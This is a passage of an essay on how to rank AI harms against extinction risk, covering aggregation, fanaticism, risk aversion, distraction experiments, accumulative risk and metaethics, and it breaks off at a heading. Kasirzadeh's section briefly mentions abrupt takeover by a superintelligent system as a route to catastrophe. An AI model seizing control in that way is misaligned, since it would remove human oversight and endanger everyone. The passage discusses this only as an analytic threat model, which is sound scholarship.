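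*On Limited Aggregation* sets out the obvious challenge of explaining why adding up harms is acceptable in one case but not in the other. Voorhoeve bases his explanation on what people may do to protect themselves. You could reasonably save yourself from paralysis instead of saving a stranger's life, but not let the stranger die to spare yourself a headache. By this test, someone who would lose her home and her carer without her disability benefit probably has a claim that can be weighed against a death, while someone whose shopping history leaks does not.

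This seems closest to what most people think, but it can fail to produce a ranking. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (2018) objects that Voorhoeve's theory requires people to choose in a circle. Suppose a harm counts only if it is at least a fifth as bad as the worst harm to anyone on the other side. Then add two million cases of serious identity theft, each a twentieth as bad as a death, to the invented example:

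- the refusals are worse than the deaths (50,000 against 20,000);
- the thefts are worse than the refusals (100,000 against 50,000);
- the deaths are worse than the thefts, because a theft is too minor to count against a death.

No harm on this list is the worst, so someone with money to spend can't simply start at the top.

*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* discusses another problem, from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which merging two losing groups and merging two winning groups can turn the losers into winners. Suppose a death scores 100, paralysis 60, a lost foot 30 and a lost thumb 15, and keep the one-fifth rule. A hospital that can save either three thumbs or one foot should save the thumbs (45 against 30). A hospital that can save either two people from paralysis or one from death should prevent the paralysis (120 against 100). But if one hospital must choose between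 the two winning groups and the two losing groups, the thumbs no longer count, because a lost thumb scores less than a fifth of the death it now competes with, and the losing groups win by 130 to 120.

The paper argues that limited aggregationists can accept this result. It is still awkward for a ranking of AI risks, because analysts decide which harms to group together. On limited aggregation, merging "discrimination" with "loss of privacy" could change which risk ranks first, even though nobody suffers any more or less.

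### Tiny chances of enormous losses

These cases treat every harm as certain, but a catastrophe may never happen. In a ranking by expected harm, a large enough loss can outrank anything, however unlikely it is. If there could be 10⁵² future people, as one estimate has it, a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of preventing all those lives would have an expected cost of a trillion lives:

10⁵² × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹²

When outcomes are weighed by expected value, even a tiny probability of a vast enough gain or loss can outweigh any real harm. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many regard it as a reason to reject expected value.

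Hayden Wilkinson accepts the label in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making vast numbers of blissful lives possible in the distant future. He acknowledges that choosing the physics looks absurd but argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse.

One of his arguments can be applied to harms. A 99.9% chance of losing a billion lives seems worse than a certain loss of a million, and a slightly lower chance of losing a trillion seems worse again. Many such steps, each with a slightly lower probability and a far greater loss, lead to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If "worse than" is transitive, this is worse than the million certain deaths. Anyone who disagrees must say that at some step, no increase in the loss could make up for a slight drop in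 probability. This is Norcross's argument with probabilities in place of headaches, and people who accept one will find it hard to dismiss the other.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let irrelevant facts affect their choices. For example, which charity a donor should support today might depend on how well people's lives went in ancient Egypt, even though her gift can't affect those people.

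The charge of fanaticism doesn't apply to everyone who puts extinction first. Even the sceptics in the eight-week debate on AI risk ended with an estimate of 0.12%, about 1 in 830, and people routinely insure against less likely losses. The charge has more force against someone who puts the probability at one in a trillion and relies on an astronomical future population to justify putting extinction first.

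### Caution, weak evidence and a change of order

Expected harm gives the worst possibilities no extra weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may give them some. In her theory, a function r represents the person's attitude to risk. For a risk that either causes a harm of severity s, with probability p, or does nothing, the formula is:

Risk-weighted harm = [1 − r(1 − p)] × s

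If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected harm. If r(x) = x², the person is cautious and gives an unlikely disaster almost twice its usual weight. As an invented example, suppose everyday harms from AI are certain to be as bad as 1.2 million deaths, and AI has a 0.01% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people.

| Method | Everyday harms | Extinction | Which is greater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1.2 million | 0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 820,000 | Everyday harms |
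| Risk aversion | 1.2 million | (1 − 0.9999²) × 8.2 billion ≈ 1.64 million | Extinction |
| Risk aversion, with the probability halved for weak evidence | 1.2 million | (1 − 0.99995²) × 8.2 billion ≈ 820,000 | Everyday harms |

The last row is for someone who distrusts the 0.01% because it comes from judgement rather than a record of past cases. She halves it, which cancels the effect of her caution. Three people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about how to rank the harms.

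Halving is arbitrary. Weak evidence doesn't show that an estimate is too high, and a cautious person might treat it as a reason to assume the worst. A discount is easier to justify when there is reason to suspect exaggeration. For example, people who take up AI safety may have been unusually worried to begin with.

Some people would ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He thought such a man disregards that risk. But when a disaster can happen in several ways, the result can depend on whether an analyst counts them together or separately. A 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction is above Buffon's threshold, but an analyst who splits it into three equally likely routes gets three risks of 1 in 15,000 and ignores them all.

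Caution doesn't always favour preventing extinction, either. In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), Richard Pettigrew applies a theory like Buchak's to the whole future. The worst possibility is then a long future full of misery, rather than an empty world, and a sufficiently risk-averse longtermist might have to prefer that humanity ends sooner. Most people would reject one of the assumptions instead. Still, "better safe than sorry" is not clear guidance until someone decides which outcome is worst.

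Limited aggregation needs a rule for handling risk. One option is to discount each person's claim by the probability of the harm. If extinction has a 0.01% chance, each person alive then has a claim worth one ten-thousandth of a death. That is far too small to count against a wrongful benefit refusal, so a risk with 820,000 expected deaths is left out of the comparison. The alternative is to consider what people would suffer if the disaster happened, which makes every claim a claim about a death. But under that rule, even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody could keep headaches from counting at all. People who favour limited aggregation disagree about which rule to use, and for AI the choice could decide whether catastrophe ranks first or isn't considered.

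### Who suffers, and who is responsible

Many researchers who put present harms first don't think the size of the totals is the main question. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, are among the best known. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with two colleagues, about the costs and biases of large language models. When an open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to pause because of possible future dangers, the four replied that harms from AI are real and present, and result from what people and companies do. They listed worker exploitation, mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

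Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a set of ideologies with roots in the eugenics movement, and argue that its supporters use the promise of a future utopia to excuse harm to marginalised people now. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build systems with a defined purpose. Torres has criticised longtermist calculations for making almost any present suffering look trivial beside trillions of imagined future lives.

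Critics from poorer countries have made related complaints. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that people shouldn't dismiss existential risks entirely, but questions why those risks should rank first. It accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this worry "deferred justice", in which equality is put off until speculative dangers are dealt with.

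The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why such harms may deserve extra weight. The tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. Many of the parents had a migrant background and little money. They hadn't agreed to this, the harm was certain, and the party responsible is known. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

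Many moral philosophers think a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. If harms to disadvantaged people count three times as much, the 200,000 hypothetical benefit refusals are as bad as 150,000 deaths instead of 50,000. But the same weighting applies to disasters, since pandemics tend to hit poor people hard and extinction would kill every disadvantaged person alive. If the pathogen's victims are as badly off as the benefit claimants, both harms are multiplied by three and their ranking doesn't change.

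Consent doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of harm either. The Dutch parents didn't consent to the algorithm, and the world's eight billion people haven't consented to a few companies taking even a small risk of killing them. Lack of consent is as serious an objection to reckless AI development as it is to wrongful benefit refusals.

Knowing who caused the harm makes more of a difference. It is usually worse to harm people than to fail to prevent someone else from harming them, so the Dutch government had a special duty to stop the false accusations before it worried about distant dangers. A foundation uninvolved in the scandal had no such duty. Responsibility therefore helps determine who should act on a harm first, but it doesn't show that the harm itself is worse. An AI company that knowingly takes a serious risk of catastrophe also has a special duty, even if the harm hasn't happened.

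People who put extinction first often reply that they are the ones who take equality seriously. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, the value of someone's happiness doesn't depend on when they live. Future people are easy to ignore because they can't vote, protest or sue, but there may be a great many of them, so on this reasoning equal concern for everyone favours protecting the future.

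That is a good reply to someone who favours present people simply because they are present. It is much weaker against someone who gives priority to the worst off and expects future generations to be richer than the poor are today. It also doesn't address Gebru and Bender's factual case. They doubt that language models are on the way to the kind of intelligence that could threaten humanity, so they see the choice as one between real victims and a fiction. If they changed their minds, some of the moral disagreement might remain, but probably much less.

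### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* specifically replies to. The claim that such talk distracts people is separate from the claim that present harms are worse. Finding out whether talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination would not show which of the two is worse. The distraction claim is largely empirical, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of it.

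Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines and short texts about AI as an existential threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

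The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But participants didn't become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs in any consistent way. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. All groups in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

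In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is evidence against a drop as large as 0.42.

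This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about governments and funders. Participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas a regulator with fifty staff has to take people off one problem to put them on another. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, not to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

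A fuller version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which brings in investment and gives technology executives more influence, and that this investment and influence draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each link. The alarm may not have caused the investment, since ChatGPT's success could have caused both. Companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

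Research on AI safety is largely separate from research on AI ethics, which studies problems such as bias and accountability. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model judge 3,555 papers from both fields, and it classed 95.4% as not engaging with the tensions between them. Neither result shows that one field takes resources from the other. Roytburg and Miller's collection contains 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety doesn't seem to have crowded ethics out, although two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics.

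To test whether concern about extinction diverts money from present AI harms, researchers would have to find out how donors would otherwise have used the money. A donor who gives $10 million to prevent extinction might otherwise have spent it on fair lending algorithms, malaria nets or personal luxuries, and only the first would support the distraction claim. Researchers could also compare how regulators divided their time before and after extinction became a political topic in 2023.

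Campaigners may have little reason to focus on extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that the public becomes more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want researchers to count any work that reduces harm from AI as AI safety and judge each project on its merits, partly because what counts as AI safety affects which experts politicians listen to.

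### When everyday harms lead to catastrophe

Everyday harms and catastrophe may not be true alternatives. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. The decisive route is abrupt, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until a shock that a healthy society would survive causes an irreversible collapse.

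She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official information. Governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

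One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim about how fast trouble can spread, but it is weak evidence that the damage could be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

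Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or privacy can organise, vote and strike, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downwards. But Jedlička also thinks the conflict over AI could itself become one of the most serious disruptions.

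*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for a more modest version of the idea, that everyday harms can make other existential risks worse even if they don't cause the collapse themselves. For example, a population that no longer trusts any source of information may handle an engineered pandemic badly.

If either version is right, a ranking should count everyday harms twice: once for what they do to their victims, and again for how much they raise the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a wave of AI-generated disinformation raises the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 (an invented figure). That adds 82,000 expected deaths, even if the disinformation kills nobody directly:

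0.00001 × 8.2 billion = 82,000

This also changes what limited aggregation implies. On that view, no number of trivial privacy losses, even five billion, can outweigh a death. But if the same data helps a government build a surveillance state that starts a war, the claims of the people who die in that war do count.

Nobody knows how large the increase in probability is, and it may be harder to estimate than the chance of a sudden takeover because the damage could build up without any incident to record. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that talks to someone in distress. Each reply can be sympathetic and break no rule, but months of such replies can change how the person thinks and what they ask next.

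The accumulative route gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about everyday harms, but not about all of them equally. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications. Hacked power grids and lost trust in elections matter a great deal on this route, while wrongly refusing disability benefits to a small and powerless group may hardly affect civilisation's stability. Someone who cared about everyday harms only as a path to collapse would rank the harm to that group near the bottom, which is what Gebru and Bender object to.

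## If a ranking rests on values, is it only a matter of opinion?

Anyone who ranks AI risks has to weigh money against deaths, future people against present ones, and many small harms against a few large ones. Evidence can't make those choices, and some people conclude that the ranking is just opinion. They may only mean that it depends on values or that experts disagree about it. The more serious charge is that nothing could make it right or wrong:

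- every ranking of AI risks rests on value judgements;
- value judgements are neither true nor false, or are true only for the person who makes them;
- so no ranking is better than another.

Rankings do rest on value judgements. *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* treats the mixture of facts and values as a direct consequence of the standard definition of risk. But rankings also rest on probabilities, death counts and arithmetic. If an analyst thinks a pathogen would kill 2,000 people when it would kill two million, correcting the number improves her ranking, even if value judgements are only opinions. So the argument that rankings are only opinion because they rest on values could at most show that, among rankings that get the facts equally right, none is better than another.

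People who agree on every fact about AI risks can still rank them differently because they disagree about how much future generations matter. Whether that makes a ranking only a matter of opinion depends on whether value judgments can be true or false, which philosophers have long debated.

### Five theories about one sentence

Most people would agree that extinction would be worse than a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but philosophers disagree about what that statement means.

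**Moral realists** think a ranking that rests on values can still state a fact. In *Realism, Moral*, Sayre-McCord (2013) divides their view into two claims: people who make moral judgements are trying to report moral facts, and some of those judgements are true because such facts exist. On this view, a whole society could be wrong about how bad extinction is, just as it could be wrong about the age of the Earth.

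The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts opponents of moral realism into those who deny that moral properties exist and those who think they exist but depend on people in some way.

**Error theorists** agree with realists that the sentence is meant to report a moral fact, but they think there are no such facts. The Australian philosopher John Mackie is the best known of them. On his view, it is false that extinction would be worse and also false that the pandemic would be.

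**Expressivists** also don't rely on moral facts, but they don't claim that anybody is making an error. They think the sentence expresses an attitude, such as a greater dread of extinction or a firmer resolve to prevent it. Attitudes don't describe the world, so this view seems to support the argument.

Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, argues that people can still call moral claims true. On his view, quasi-realism, someone who says "it's true that extinction would be worse" is only repeating that extinction would be worse. Someone who says "I might be wrong about that" is admitting that she could feel differently if she were better informed, more imaginative or more consistent, and that this would be an improvement. Blackburn can even make sense of the claim that extinction would be worse even if everybody came to welcome it, because the speaker is refusing to let the badness of extinction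 depend on what people feel.

In 2007, Andy Egan found a problem with the view that I am mistaken only when some improvement in my outlook would change my mind. On this view, if one of my values is so basic that no improvement would change it, it can't be mistaken, but other people's equally basic values can be if they conflict with mine. This asymmetry is awkward, but it affects only a person's deepest values, and most judgements about AI risk are far less basic.

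**Relativists** think a claim that one harm is worse than another is true or false relative to somebody's standards. In the crudest version, speakers are reporting their own attitudes. If Jane says that extinction would be worse and Eric denies it, Jane is saying that she disapproves of it more and Eric is saying that he doesn't. Both are right, and they aren't disagreeing. The obvious objection is that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces this objection to G. E. Moore in 1912. More careful relativists use standards that a group shares, so a member can be wrong about what those standards imply. Others use the standards of whoever assesses the claim, so nobody can consistently judge both Jane and Eric to be right.

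**Constructivists** think moral truths exist but depend on what people would accept if they reasoned correctly. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Sharon Street asks what follows from a person's own values once she knows the non-moral facts and has thought everything through. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, expects every rational person to reach the same basic moral commitments. Street disagrees, and accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything would have no reason to stop torturing people.

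| Theory | What the sentence does | Can a ranking's values be mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Reports a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Yes |
| Constructivism | Reports what people would accept if they reasoned well | Yes, if good reasoning would lead people to reject them |
| Expressivism (Blackburn's) | Expresses an attitude, which people may call true | Yes, if a better outlook would not include them |
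| Relativism | Reports what some set of standards implies | Yes by a given standard, but no standard is correct for everyone |
| Error theory | Tries to report a fact and fails | Yes, every claim that one harm is morally worse is false |

Crude relativism comes closest to supporting the argument that rankings are only opinion, because on that view a person who knows her own attitudes can't be wrong about values. But "no ranking is better than another" sounds like a value judgement too. If error theorists are right that all value judgements are false, this one is false as well. A relativist can call it true only by standards that treat all rankings as equally good, and an expressivist will take it as a sign of indifference between rankings. Hardly anyone is that indifferent. Even people who say that it's all opinion wouldn't defend a ranking that treated chatbots' spelling mistakes as worse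 than nuclear war.

The argument's defenders could retreat to the claim that no ranking is better *independently of everyone's attitudes and standards*. Relativists and error theorists can accept that. An official defending her ranking would then have to appeal to values that her audience holds or could come to hold, but she has to do that anyway if she wants to persuade anybody.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

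In 1977 Mackie argued against the existence of moral facts by pointing to the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and social classes. He thought people's different ways of life explained this variation better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them badly. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Similarly, an AI safety researcher might rank extinction first because she and her colleagues have built their careers on studying it, and a civil rights lawyer might rank discrimination first for the same sort of reason.

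Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he put that down to speculation on inadequate evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mackie's explanation of moral disagreement is compatible with moral facts. A woman may believe that a bridge is sound because she grew up in a family of engineers, and the bridge may still be sound. To conclude from disagreement that there are no moral facts, Mackie needs another premise, such as David Wiggins's idea that under favourable conditions people will tend to agree on what is true. On that premise, only disagreement that would survive the best conditions is a problem for moral realists.

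Realists reply that most moral disagreement would disappear if people knew the facts and reasoned well. People argue about the death penalty partly because they disagree about its effects. Self-interest and prejudice distort moral judgement, and many people have never tried to make their moral beliefs consistent. Much of the dispute about AI fits this reply. The podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' study disagreed about extinction mostly because they disagreed about causes and forecasts. In Schubert and colleagues' survey, people were more likely to agree with Parfit when reminded to consider the long term.

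This reply is disputed. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) criticises the version that says the two sides share the same underlying values. Some real cases are also hard to explain away. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people in the 1950s and found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he didn't think differences in factual belief could explain. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett traced the greater tolerance of violent retaliation among white people in the American South to settlers from herding communities, where a fierce reputation protected a man's cattle. Some philosophers tentatively argue that this difference might persist even under ideal conditions.

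In ranking AI risks, the best candidate for a question that is only a matter of opinion is probably whether it is bad when good lives never begin. The philosophers on both sides know each other's arguments, and no discovery about AI would settle the dispute. Parfit thought in 1984 that non-religious ethics was too young for anyone to give up hope of agreement. That was reasonable, but philosophers still disagree about this question four decades later.

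A realist could concede that some moral questions have correct answers and others don't. Perhaps there is no fact about whether a stolen election is worse than 50,000 deaths, even though extinction is definitely worse than losing a tenth of humanity. But people argue most fiercely about questions that don't seem vague to them. If questions about future generations had no correct answer, you would expect at least some of the careful philosophers who debate them to notice and stop being so confident.

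The argument may also rule out too much, since philosophers disagree about free will, the nature of numbers and Mackie's argument itself. Russ Shafer-Landau writes that if intractable disagreement shows that a subject has no facts, "the whole of philosophy must be demoted". That would include the claim that disagreement shows a subject has no facts. Mackie could answer that his argument relies on more than disagreement alone, but he would then have to show that moral disagreement is different in kind. Enoch seems roughly right to conclude, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, that some arguments of this type clearly fail and that others challenge realism without refuting it.

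Disagreement about values may be a stronger reason to doubt that we know the correct ranking than to doubt that there is one. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that you don't know a moral claim is true if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. On this principle, there could be a correct ranking of AI risks that nobody currently knows. The principle wouldn't apply to every moral claim, since almost all ethicists agree that pain is bad.

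### Do most philosophers think there are moral facts?

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed professional philosophers on a hundred questions, including whether they accepted moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered that question accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26% favoured anti-realism and 13% gave another answer.

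A smaller group of 1,024 answered a more detailed question and could choose more than one option. Of these, 32% favoured naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are part of the natural world, and 27% favoured non-naturalism, the view that they are facts of their own kind. Smaller shares favoured constructivism (21%), expressivism (11%) and error theory (5%).

These figures count strongly against the claim that philosophers have shown values to be mere opinion. They don't prove realism, because the majority could share a mistake, and people who expect to find moral facts may be more likely to become philosophers. Respondents may also have read the question in different ways. Constructivists, for example, could reasonably call themselves realists, since they think some moral claims are true, or anti-realists, since they think the truth depends on people. The online comment *I think there's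 enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* expresses confidence that the survey answers reflect different interpretations, though probably not wildly different ones.

Even if every philosopher accepted moral realism, they could still disagree about which moral theory is correct, and so about how to rank AI risks. In the same survey, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology (the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) and 31% consequentialism.

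### What stays objective on every theory

Some claims about a ranking are objective whichever of the five theories is right. For example, the invented weapon has an expected harm of 80 million deaths, and the sceptics put the chance of extinction at 0.12%. If only people alive today count and expected harm decides the order, the weapon is the greater risk. A realist and an error theorist both have to accept this, because the value judgements are all in the condition and the conclusion follows from it by multiplication.

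Conditional claims like this are also true when the weights are terrible. If the deaths of red-haired people count for nothing, a disaster that kills only red-haired people ranks last. That ranking follows from the weights, but it is no reason to ignore the disaster, so somebody still has to decide which weights to use.

Showing that a ranking conflicts with its maker's own values doesn't require claiming that there are moral facts either. The Delphi study's severity scale doesn't keep the dollar value of a death constant, so it probably misrepresents its creators' own values. Similarly, an official contradicts himself if he says that every death counts equally but ranks a pandemic in poor countries below a smaller, equally likely one in rich countries, purely because of where the victims live.

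An official whose judgements conflict could say he doesn't mind. The conflict is a matter of logic, but "you ought to be consistent" is a norm, and Parfit argued that people who deny that there are moral truths will find it hard to maintain that there are truths about what is rational to believe. But if the official accepts the contradictions, he can't use his own ranking, because it will imply both that he should fund a programme and that he shouldn't.

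How people rank risks depends on their beliefs about the world as well as their values. If Gebru and Bender are wrong about where language models are heading, for example, their own values would support their ranking less strongly.

### Objectivity without freedom from values

In *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, Hermansson (2012) argues that analysts shouldn't abandon objectivity as an ideal, though she accepts that every risk can be described in several ways and that risk involves value judgements and emotions. People who say that risk rankings can't be objective often assume that an objective analyst has no values. Hermansson rejects this assumption and draws on feminist epistemology, which studies how social position affects what people know, to interpret objectivity in a way that depends more on context.

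Helen Longino, a philosopher in this tradition, considers a community objective to the extent that it has places for criticism, public standards for judging that criticism, members who change their minds in response, and an equal hearing for qualified people. By this test, the Delphi study does well at letting experts criticise each other and change their minds, but badly at giving people an equal hearing, because so few of its experts came from outside Europe and North America.

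Hoyningen-Huene (2023) argues in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* that freedom from values is at best a means to objectivity or a sign of it. He adds that value judgements about the costs of error don't threaten the objectivity of science, because they don't lower its existing standards of evidence. Risk researcher Terje Aven says in the University of Stavanger podcast that scientific procedures can reduce the influence of social factors on a risk assessment but can't remove it.

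A group could pass all of Longino's tests and still agree on bad values, especially if the people those values harm aren't members. Open criticism makes a ranking more trustworthy, but a realist would say it doesn't make the ranking true.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The argument that a ranking based on values is only a matter of opinion treats facts and values as separable. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that they often cannot be separated, because many ordinary words both describe and evaluate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains, someone who calls Jane courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones such as good and wrong, which evaluate without describing much.

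Niklas Möller argues in *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009) that "risk" and "safety" are thick too. He says risk doesn't reduce to probability and harm, because a judgement about risk also involves how uncertain our knowledge is, how the danger is distributed, and where the borders of the concept lie. If two AI systems had the same estimated chance of failure, but one estimate came from years of testing and the other from a quick guess, most people would call only the tested system safe.

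CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on PHIL-RISK, a European research project about risk and safety, reaches the same conclusion. It says the two concepts are more like justice than like water or electrons, but that the values they involve don't undermine their objective side. For example, whether a bridge is safe depends on the bridge itself as well as on what we care about.

An argument by the philosopher John McDowell supports the view that the factual and evaluative sides of a word like "harm" can't be separated. Suppose an outsider who doesn't understand why anyone minds being harmed tries to learn the word from examples. She hears that losing your job to a machine is a harm and that losing a chess game to one isn't. McDowell would expect her to misjudge new cases, because the examples of harm have nothing in common that she could recognise without understanding why people mind it.

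R. M. Hare and Blackburn disagree, and think we can separate the description from the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "lewd" to make a similar point. Many people accept that something is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it, so they avoid the word or put it in scare quotes. The same can happen with "harm". Someone who hopes that wiser machines will succeed us could agree with every prediction about human extinction and still deny that it would be a harm overall. We seem to understand this person, which suggests that we can state the prediction without the evaluation. Blackburn adds that we need to separate the two to criticise a word used to praise or condemn the wrong things.

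Even if Putnam is right, rankings may not be objective. "Chaste" both describes and evaluates, as "safe" does, but a society that ranked people by chastity would have no special claim to the truth. Möller's work is more useful as a warning about what an analyst leaves out by reporting only probability multiplied by deaths.

### What if you aren't sure which moral theory is right?

A person can believe that some ranking is correct and still not know which values it should use. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that she should treat doubt about morality much like doubt about facts. Where she can compare moral theories, she should judge how good or bad each option is under each theory, and weight each judgment by how likely she thinks that theory is to be true.

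Suppose Mei accepts the figures for the weapon and extinction. She is 90% confident that only people alive today count, and gives 10% to the view that a trillion future lives count as well. Extinction's expected harm is 9.8 million deaths on the view she favours and 1.21 billion lost lives on the other:

0.9 × 9.8 million + 0.1 × 1.21 billion ≈ 130 million

The weapon's expected harm is 80 million on both views if the population recovers afterwards. So Mei should rank extinction first, even though she is 90% confident in a view that puts the weapon first. Extinction moves ahead of the weapon once she gives a probability of just under 6% to the view that future lives count.

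Mei could instead act on whichever theory she finds most likely, and rank the weapon first. But the result then depends on how she divides up the theories. If she gave 40% probability to the view that only present people matter and 20% to each of three views on which future people matter too, she would ignore future people despite being 60% confident that they matter.

Jacob Ross argued in 2006 that a theory on which all options are equally good gives no reason to prefer one, so a person can set it aside when she decides. Mei can therefore go on ranking risks even if she suspects that Mackie's error theory is right and nothing matters, as long as she isn't certain of it.

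The most serious objection, which Edward Gracely raised in 1996, is that moral theories share no common unit. Mei's sum assumes that the death of a living person is equally bad on both theories, so that the second theory simply adds a trillion lives to the total. Neither theory requires this assumption, though it may seem natural. She could instead scale the theories so that the gap between the two risks is equally large on each. The weapon would then rank first, by 0.9 to 0.1. Mei can't work out which scale to use from facts about AI or from either theory.

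Some moral theories provide only a ranking, with no amounts to scale. A person who thinks certain rights must never be violated, for example, may put one harm above another without having any idea how many times worse it is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest different methods for such cases, including one that works like an election, with each theory's ranking of the options weighted by the theory's probability.

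A common unit can also let one theory dominate, which is another form of fanaticism. If Mei gave even a tiny chance to a theory on which an astronomical number of future lives is at stake, that theory could outweigh everything else she believes. To avoid this, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed an imaginary parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Mei's ten delegates for future generations might give way on fraud and privacy in return for some money to prevent extinction, but they couldn't outvote the other ninety on everything. The outcome would depend on the bargaining rules, which Mei would also have to choose.

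## Can people with different values agree on a ranking?

An imaginary parliament may help Mei settle her own conflicting views, but a government that wants to rank AI risks has to deal with real people who hold different values and can reject the result. Hardly anyone has tried this with AI, though officials and researchers have ranked other dangers, including pollution, hazards at school and drugs.

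### How the EPA ranked pollution

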